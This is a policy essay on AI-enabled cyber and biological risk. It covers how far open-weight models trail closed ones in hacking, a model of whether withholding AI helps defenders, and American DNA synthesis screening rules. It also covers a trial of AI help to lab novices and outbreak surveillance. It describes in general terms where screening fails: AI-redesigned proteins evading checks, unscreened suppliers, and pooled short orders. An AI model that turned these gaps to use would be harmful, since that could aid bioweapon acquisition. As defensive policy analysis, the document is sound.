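OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, in September 2026. AISI tested it with its hacking safeguards switched off on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra took over the network in every run it completed, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

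AISI's test was easier than a real break-in. Nobody was monitoring the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a downloadable model with this ability and no safeguards would be a serious problem for a company that doesn't monitor its network. Adding the measured lags to Astra's release date gives a rough idea of when such a model might arrive.

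| Lag used | Months | Public equivalent of a September 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, May 2026 figure | 4 | January 2027 |
| Hacking, AISI's July 2026 figure | 4–7 | January to April 2027 |
| Hacking, Lee and Barry's October 2026 figure | 6–7 | March to April 2027 |
| Hacking, AISI's internal tests from 2025 | 6–10 | March to July 2027 |

The simplest reason to doubt these dates is that a lag measures the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched, and the newest closed model may stay ahead for a longer or shorter time. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI says its lag figure does not predict whether open models will repeat those advances. Kimi K3 failed on all 41 Chrome flaws, which suggests that they are harder to copy than earlier ones.

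The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain part of the difficulty. A developer who trains on a closed model's answers can copy only what that model will produce, and the versions sold to the public have safeguards that block much offensive hacking. If Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, OpenAI's safeguards would slow imitators as well as criminals, and the lag in hacking ability could grow while the lag in general ability stayed the same.

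The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish weights. All the leading open-weight models in these tests come from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government could interrupt the supply. The Wire China (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called in a July speech for encouraging open-source AI and also warned about how fast AI was advancing. The article suggests that limits on open weights may now be necessary.

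The date would also come sooner if someone stole Astra's weights, or improved an existing public model without training a new one. And the lag may have started before September. Steven Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, notes that DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it, but that OpenAI had reportedly been using something like o1 internally for some months by then. Another company could likewise have an unannounced model as strong as Astra, and the public would then get less warning than we would expect from the lag between announcements.

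Many people might also lack the hardware to run a public equivalent at first, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked specialised processors for Kimi K3.

Adler led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, and his main concern was biology. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help relatively ordinary people make biological weapons. Adler argued that other developers would soon reach the same level and that some would publish their weights. With a four-month lag, the weights of an equivalent model would have been public by about September 2025. That date is only an extrapolation, because the lag studies did not measure help with biological weapons, but it is a reason to doubt that much of Toner's buffer for known pathogens remains.

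### Whom a delay holds back

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Daniel Commey, 2026) argues that the value of withholding a model for longer depends on who else can get something equivalent. Foreign intelligence services and well-funded criminals can steal weights, distil a closed model, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign release. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software often can't. Restricting the model may therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is supposed to stop.

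ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* gives a real example of the problem. American developers give only a few hundred approved organisations access to their most capable hacking models, and nobody choosing those organisations can know who will be attacked next.

Commey turns the argument into a mathematical model with capable adversaries, ordinary defenders, and opportunistic attackers who lack the resources to find a substitute themselves. While a developer withholds a model, adversaries and defenders each get an adequate substitute at a random time. Each group has a constant rate, so its chance of success in the next week is the same however long it has waited. If the rate is *r* a year, the average wait is 1/*r* years, and the chance of having a substitute within *t* years is 1 − exp(−*rt*).

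For illustration, Commey assumes that capable adversaries get a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. He sets the rate for opportunists close to zero. Releasing the model gives everyone access at once, so a group's gain from release is the chance that it would otherwise still lack a substitute.

| Group | Has a substitute after a year of restriction | Gain from immediate release |
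|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0% | about 100 points |

If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, release helps defenders more, unless defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. For example, if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, release helps adversaries about 3.7 times as much as defenders. Release can also help adversaries more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

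The last row of the table gives the main argument against release. Opportunists have almost no other way to get the capability, so withholding the model denies them nearly all of it. If there are many opportunists, or each can do a lot of damage, this benefit outweighs the harm to defenders. Commey also counts the permanent loss of control against publication. If either the harm from opportunists or the loss of control is serious enough, restricting the model is better, however quickly capable adversaries find substitutes.

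He compares four policies by subtracting harm from benefits over time, with less weight on the future. The policies are keeping the model closed, giving selected defenders early access before publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and publishing them with almost no safeguards. In his illustrative baseline, early access for defenders does best, followed closely by immediate release with safeguards, and then by keeping the model closed.

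Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. In the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, keeping the model closed was the best policy 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges he allowed each number to take, so they are not the odds that a policy is right. Across all combinations, keeping the model closed was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with his narrowest ranges and 32.3 per cent with his widest.

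Commey's result for open release with safeguards depends on the generous assumption that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, even though capable users can remove them. Once one of those users publishes a version with the safeguards removed, the release becomes much like one without safeguards, which ranks last in his baseline.

The model makes it harder to defend either restriction or release by appealing to safety in general. A company that sells access profits from restriction whether or not defenders use the extra time, so its claim to be giving defenders time needs evidence of what they did with it. A company that publishes an AI model to win users does not bear most of the harm from misuse, so its claim to be helping defenders also needs evidence.

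### The chance that a head start works

Giving selected defenders a model early is useful only if they turn it into working protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the weights become public. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders finish deploying their protection, *s* the rate at which adversaries obtain substitutes, and *t* the length of the window in years. Commey's formula is:

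chance of success = m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)t))

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversaries if there were no deadline. The term in the larger brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

This example uses a window of four months, the short end of the measured lags, and Commey's rate of 0.95 for adversaries. If defenders need a year on average, *m* is 1. The fraction is 1/1.95, or 0.51, and the second part is 1 − exp(−0.65), or 0.48, so the chance is their product, about 25 per cent. If defenders need three months on average, *m* is 4 and the chance rises to about 65 per cent.

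| Average time to deploy protection | 4-month window | 7-month window | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | 35% | 51% |
| About 5 months (Commey's baseline) | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| 3 months | 65% | 76% | 81% |

The formula also lets people compare ways of improving the odds. From a starting point of 25 per cent, halving the rate at which adversaries find a substitute raises the chance to only 26 per cent, because the window usually closes first. Doubling the window to eight months instead raises it to 37 per cent, and halving the average deployment time to six months, with the original window, raises it to 42 per cent. With windows this short, faster deployment by defenders helps more than better protection against theft, although a developer may find theft easier to control.

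All these rates are illustrative. Commey says nobody has measured the real speeds of adversaries and defenders, and warns that the lag between release dates differs from the time an actor needs to get a usable substitute. If capable adversaries needed only four months on average, *s* would be 3, and the chances in a four-month window would fall to 18 per cent for the slower defenders and 52 per cent for the faster ones.

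The formula describes a single typical deployment. For many organisations, it gives the average share that would have protection in time, 65 per cent, and attackers can look for the other 35 per cent. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Papadatos called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Delangue's point applies to a mail provider that updates one filter for all its customers, but Papadatos is right about the many organisations that have to install and test each repair themselves.

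The people who deploy defences also have limited time, so they may deploy them more slowly just when everyone needs them. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, Nathan Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that emergency responders were under strain. He took this as a sign that the system was working. Perhaps it was, but responders with a backlog will be slower to deal with the next flaw.

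Commey recommends tying public release to results, such as tested repairs and a list of the systems they protect, rather than to a date alone. That would help with a developer's own model but can't delay a competitor's equivalent, so the developer would also have to reconsider its plan whenever someone else published one.

Assuming a constant rate also makes slow defences look better than they are. It implies that a project lasting a year on average has a 28 per cent chance of finishing within four months. That may be reasonable for repairing software, where some teams finish in days, but it is wrong for any defence with a minimum duration. If a new vaccine needs at least six months of testing and manufacture, it cannot arrive within four months. Governments have already spent years on rules for checking DNA orders. Defences like these will come too late if work on them starts only after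 a closed model demonstrates the danger.

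## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A person following a model's advice on building a virus needs physical genetic material, and scientists usually buy long pieces of it from specialist companies. Before making anything, these companies can check what was ordered and who ordered it, a process the industry calls synthesis screening. Like other defences outside the model, these checks work no matter where the customer learned what to order.

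### Why the DNA supply is a good place to intervene

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. A genome is an organism's complete sequence of letters. Anyone can read the genomes of many viruses online, and some are short. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, has about 30,000 letters, while a human genome has 3 billion. A synthesis company makes pieces of DNA from a text file of letters, and skilled researchers can join the pieces into a complete viral genome without a natural sample of the virus.

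*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes the fullest case for intervening here. The staff and their research partners compared more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt an attempt to make a biological weapon, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found synthetic DNA the most promising. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic virus requires it, whereas an attacker who can't get a particular laboratory animal can switch to a virus that doesn't need one. An order for DNA also reveals far more about a buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes does. Gene-length DNA is hard to make at home, so the market is small. About 200 companies sell it worldwide, 33 per cent of them in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union.

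Sentinel funds some of the projects it recommends, but it acknowledges the limits of the argument. Someone who already has a live pathogen can modify it, which is far easier than building one from nothing. There is also no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, which is one reason some companies don't screen.

Synthetic DNA is no longer expensive. According to IFP, the first synthetic poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002, and the same material would now cost less than $1,000. The remaining obstacles are getting a supplier to fill the order and then doing the laboratory work, and AI could make the laboratory work easier.

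### How much AI helped novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Answering questions differs from doing laboratory work, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

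The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to also have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and blocked AI tools for the other 76. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

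Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

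The smaller measures mostly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55 per cent succeeded. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group got through. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, which they had registered in advance.

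The trial can't show how much help a newer model would give. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. CAISI placed the open-weight GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, a newer model than any the participants used. Developers may also be able to fix some of what held participants back easily. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A later analysis of the participants' chats by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, found that wrong advice was common. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that they also lacked manual skill, and a more accurate model would help less with that.

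The trial by Hong and colleagues did not test whether people could get the materials. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose from an inventory that included ready-made DNA fragments. Outside the trial, they would first have needed a supplier willing to sell them the DNA.

### How a supplier handles an order

When a customer orders synthetic DNA, such as the sequence for a smallpox virus protein, the company's software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under the American rules of 2024, companies compared every stretch of 200 nucleotides and could use any software they liked, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A match is called a sequence of concern, but companies could exempt sequences that match a listed organism and pose no known risk. This exemption matters because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with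 harmless ones.

Sequence checks are cheap, and IFP says free software can compare thousands of nucleotide pairs a second. Deciding what counts as dangerous is harder, and companies use different databases because no government has published a sufficiently detailed standard. An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk in the hope that regulators will adopt its list. Short sequences are especially hard to judge because they carry less information, so a harmless one is more likely to resemble a dangerous one by chance.

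When screening software flags a smallpox sequence in an order, the company looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use. Jason Gammack, who runs the synthesis company Ansa Biotechnologies, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A reviewer might look for published research, confirm that the customer works where they claim to, and search sanctions lists. A vaccine researcher at a known institute would probably pass. If the answers don't hold up, the company refuses the order and loses the sale. Gammack admits that these decisions can depend on subjective judgement, and he wants standards that an outside auditor could check.

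People have done most of this work by hand. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. Gene-length orders typically cost $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, human review adds 7 to 20 per cent to the price and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2 per cent.

If a company only refuses an order, the customer can try another supplier. Reporting the customer to the police can end the attempt and may reveal that the same person has approached several suppliers. But *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that reporting is difficult for companies because they worry about their customers' trust and trade secrets.

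The company also keeps records of its orders, including those it fills. If scientists later learn that a sequence is dangerous, investigators can find out who bought it. Customers can pass DNA on after delivery, so American government guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that anyone who transfers a sequence of concern also check the recipient and record the transfer.

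### When AI rewrites the sequence

The sequence check flags orders that resemble known dangerous sequences. DNA carries the instructions for proteins, which are chains of smaller molecules that fold into a shape. Much of what a protein does depends on that shape, and quite different chains can fold into similar shapes. AI design tools can therefore propose a chain that the software doesn't recognise but that might still do the same job as a dangerous protein.

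In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, used open-source design tools to rewrite known proteins of concern. In computer tests, some of the rewritten proteins got past the screening software that suppliers used. The team then worked with four synthesis companies to close the gap before publication, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The design tools dated from about 2023, so the gap may have existed for around two years before the fix was ready.

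The researchers did not show that the rewritten proteins would be dangerous. In experiments, harmless proteins rewritten in a similar way did not reliably keep working. An attacker would need a design that evades the screening software and still works, and a computer test can't establish that it works. IFP considers the problem less urgent than it sounds for this reason, and because an attacker today could order from a company that doesn't screen.

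Better design tools could narrow that margin. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep* describes an August 2026 study from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the complete genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, but a truly new design would not match anything on a list of known threats. Several groups are therefore developing software that predicts what a sequence would do instead of checking what it resembles.

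A supplier can update its screening software as soon as a fix exists, unlike the developer of a tool that people have already downloaded. Somebody has to pay for those updates and check that suppliers install them, because a fix protects only the companies that use it.

### How many suppliers have to screen

Gammack and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* both warn that one careless supplier can defeat the system. IFP disagrees, and compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, even though fewer than 2 per cent did.

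The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a car thief steals repeatedly and wants to stay out of prison, whereas someone planning mass murder might need to succeed only once and might not care about arrest. IFP's own mathematical model also predicts less benefit from low coverage than the LoJack example suggests. It assumes that an attacker chooses a supplier, may be caught, and may try again. In this model, screening by a small minority of suppliers achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only once 50 to 60 per cent of them screen.

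A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random. Let *p* be the chance that a supplier catches the order, which is the share of suppliers that screen multiplied by the share of dangerous orders that they spot. Let *d* be the chance that a catch ends the attempt, because the police step in or the attacker gives up. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually getting the DNA is:

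(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))

The table uses invented figures and assumes that companies that screen spot 90 per cent of dangerous orders.

| Suppliers that screen | Attacker's chance if a catch never ends the attempt | If it does so half the time | If it always does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 10% |

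If nothing happens to an attacker after a refusal, even universal screening only delays them. If refusals have some consequences, raising screening coverage from 50 to 80 per cent reduces the attacker's chance of getting the DNA more than raising it from 20 to 50 per cent does. But if the attacker can identify one supplier that doesn't screen, that chance returns to 100 per cent at any of these coverage levels.

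That is why IFP wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and attackers to be unable to tell which ones don't. It warns governments against publishing a list of the companies that screen. This advice is hard to reconcile with any rule requiring researchers to buy only from approved suppliers, since researchers have to be able to find out which suppliers are approved.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many companies screen today. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who agree to check orders and customers, estimated in 2017 that they had about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. But IFP's target is based on companies rather than capacity. A small firm that skips the checks barely affects the share of capacity, yet an attacker can order from it as easily as from a large one. IFP also cites several studies in which testers posed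 as buyers and found screening inadequate across the industry. Only one has been published, and researchers have argued over its methods.

### Two decades of voluntary rules

In 2002, Cello, Paul and Wimmer announced that they had built an infectious poliovirus from published sequence data and DNA that anyone could order. Wimmer said they meant it as a warning. The work took more than two years, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (Hofman-Bang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026). In 2017 another team reported building the horsepox virus, whose genome is almost thirty times longer, in under six months for about $100,000. The suppliers did not flag the order because horsepox, which is harmless to people, was not on their screening list.

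Software for checking orders was available almost from the start. Epstein and colleagues write that after the anthrax letters of 2001, the American synthesis company Blue Heron agreed to test a program that compared orders with the genomes of listed pathogens. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed checking every order and setting up a central office to investigate matches. Two years later, a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered a small fragment of the smallpox genome under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London.

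In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and tying research funding to the use of suppliers that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and needed no regulator. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published that guidance in 2010 as *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the first such guidance from any national government.

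Companies, meanwhile, were arguing over the cost of screening. The price of synthetic DNA was falling, so human review was taking up a growing share of the revenue from each sale. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a fixed list of sequences, with no human review. The check was faster and cheaper than existing methods but less thorough, and the companies dropped the proposal within months after it was criticized.

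The US government revised its screening guidance in 2023. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the first to tie federal funding to it. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences research would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders. But suppliers only had to declare that they screened, and IFP reports that later tests found that some did it badly.

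*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of the 2024 framework. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check stretches of 200 nucleotides. From 13 October 2026, they would check stretches of 50 nucleotides and look for signs that a customer meant to assemble several short pieces into something dangerous. Nine days after the first stage began, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

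The deadline passed on 3 August 2025 with nothing new issued. The National Institutes of Health kept to the 2024 rules while other organisations paused their work on them. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that more than 400 days had gone by and that it was unclear whether a replacement existed. On 2 October, 11 days before the old framework's second stage was due, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to comply.

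Most of this delay had little to do with technology. Companies that screened paid for it themselves and lost the orders they refused to competitors, nobody had settled which sequences were dangerous, and no attack had made screening urgent. A government could solve these problems faster in an emergency, but the record gives little reason to assume it would do so within four to seven months, which is how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking.

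### The American policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Its requirements will be phased in and take full effect in October 2027. Researchers and institutions with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy in detail.

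NIST will maintain the official list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. Companies had asked governments for such a standard for almost two decades. NIST will also test suppliers and screening software by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This testing is the main improvement on the 2024 framework, under which suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the laboratory so the owner doesn't have to order it from a company. Current models make only short pieces, up to about 120 nucleotides according to the Arms Control Association, but the length they can make is increasing. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. Under NSTM-6, machines that federally funded laboratories buy may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

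Under the new reporting rules, the organisations that run the verified software will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. This partly removes the conflict of interest a company faces when reporting its own customer.

The penalties fall on recipients of federal money, who can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control who buys DNA and where they buy it.

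### What the policy leaves out

An attacker is unlikely to have a federal research grant. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen orders, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Trump's 2025 executive order was meant to cover this research, but NSTM-6 only encourages suppliers to screen all their orders.

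*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage by *Science*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes suppliers will screen everyone once they have built the system for federal customers. He welcomes the policy but criticises its exemption for orders below 50 nucleotides, fearing that someone could collect many short pieces from different companies and join them. Stopping this would require companies to share information about orders, and IFP says that work on a common system has only begun. There are also up to five times as many makers of short pieces as of gene-length DNA.

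Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only in the United States and only to newly made machines. Laboratories can keep using synthesizers they already own. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. She also warns that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch.

NIST has to do much of this work quickly, and its duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verified screening real progress but thinks the funding is uncertain. According to Congress.wiki, a House bill, H.R. 3029, would let NIST spend $5 million a year on screening tools and standards from 2026 to 2030, but the money would come from funds already meant for the agency's laboratories. Without enough money, NIST could fall behind in testing software,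 and suppliers would go back to vouching for themselves. A later president could also rewrite the policy, because it is not set in law.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would cover every company selling to American customers, including those with no federally funded buyers, and provide for audits and adversarial tests.

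The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine this bill with H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill, and pass the combined bill early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. The group proposes giving the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Even on that schedule, private buyers might not face mandatory screening until early 2028. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar requirements within the state, but Gammack argues that differing state rules would be easy to avoid and that companies need one national standard.

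Support for a law is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with scientists and former officials, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies can easily endorse this because most of the cost would fall on DNA suppliers. But many suppliers want the law too, because it would stop competitors from winning orders by skipping the checks.

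Other governments are also moving toward screening rules. As of June 2026, IFP reported that the EU had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, that New Zealand had introduced legislation, and that Britain had named mandatory screening as a priority in its 2025 security strategy. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. That estimate depends on how likely a synthetic pandemic is and how many such pandemics screening would prevent, and nobody has good data on either.

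American screening rules can influence suppliers in other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market may spread screening faster than diplomacy. IFP spoke to at least one German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American research grants. A supplier that sells nothing to Americans would not face this pressure. China has about a third of the world's suppliers, some of which already screen voluntarily, so ChinaTalk wants Washington and Beijing to discuss screening in their AI talks.

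*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeated Sentinel's 2030 targets the day after the White House issued NSTM-6. Besides 80 per cent coverage, Sentinel wants 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Even if suppliers meet both targets, some dangerous orders will get through, and an attacker may not need to order anything. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help whether a pandemic began in nature or in a laboratory.

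## Detecting and containing an outbreak when screening fails

If an attacker gets past DNA screening, or never needs to place an order, countries must rely on the defences they use against natural epidemics. The 2026 epidemic of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested most of them. Bundibugyo is a rare relative of the Zaire virus, which causes most Ebola outbreaks. The virus came from an animal, but the local tests and the licensed vaccine were for Zaire, so doctors were in much the same position as if someone had altered a familiar virus. allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by 30 November.

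### How the outbreak went unnoticed

The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill around 24 April. Bonnerot, Kasongo and colleagues (2026) report in *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected, sources say* that the laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, had test cartridges that detect only the Zaire virus. The results came back negative, and staff set the samples aside instead of sending them to the national laboratory in Kinshasa. When staff did send samples, they stored and shipped them badly. Akem and Oben (2026) report in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* that the Kinshasa laboratory found the Bundibugyo virus in eight of 13 samples on 14 May.

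That is a delay of almost three weeks, and the virus had probably been spreading for much longer. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) cites a Red Cross report of widespread fear in one district since 30 March, after a series of deaths. Genome sequences suggest the outbreak began as early as February. Health workers mistook several early infections for malaria or typhus, which are far more common there.

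Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus for nearly two decades and had tests for it. In *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, Jennifer Nuzzo (2026), an epidemiologist at Brown University, argues that a world that struggles to deploy tests for a known virus is unlikely to respond well to a new one. She wants tests that cover whole families of viruses, and more regional laboratories that can read genomes. In May, only laboratories in Kinshasa and the rebel-held city of Goma could read genomes for the Congolese outbreak.

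### Reading everything in a sample

The Bunia test looked for one particular virus. Metagenomic sequencing instead breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and reads them. Software matches the fragments to known pathogens, and scientists can study those that match nothing, according to Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. A similar approach helped when Bundibugyo first appeared, in Uganda in 2007. Tests for the known Ebola viruses were negative, so researchers randomly sequenced genetic material from patients' blood. *Whole-Genome Sequencing for High-Consequence Emerging RNA Viruses* reports that they recovered more than 70 per cent of the new virus's genome and used it to build a specific test.

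Sequencing patients' blood helps only once someone is ill enough to see a doctor. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American research group now called SecureBio Detection, worries most about a "stealth" pathogen, such as a faster-spreading HIV, that could infect huge numbers of people before doctors noticed. The group therefore sequences sewage, where one sample can represent a whole city. Its network, CASPER, collected 1,206 samples from 27 American sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). The group also searches the data for signs of genetic engineering.

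This takes a lot of sequencing, because most of the genetic material in sewage comes from other microbes. The group typically reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample. If one pair in 100 million came from a new virus, only about ten of the pairs would be from that virus.

Most American sewage monitoring is cheaper and narrower. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a national system that tests for chosen pathogens, which numbered 31 by the end of 2024. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system grew from 295 sites covering about 12 per cent of the population in 2020 to more than 1,800 covering about 45 per cent in 2024. The median time from taking a sample to reporting the result fell from 14 days in 2022 to seven. The system made some of the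 first detections of the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in 2021. The Gentle Light's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease monitoring*, a news summary, describes studies that found measles in sewage before doctors diagnosed anyone, days earlier in one case and about ten weeks earlier in another.

The network took years to build, but adding a known pathogen to it was much faster. When bird flu spread among dairy cattle, the number of sites testing for that type of flu rose from 25 in 2023 to 551 in 2024. The network would still miss a virus that nobody had thought to test for, and it covers mainly cities.

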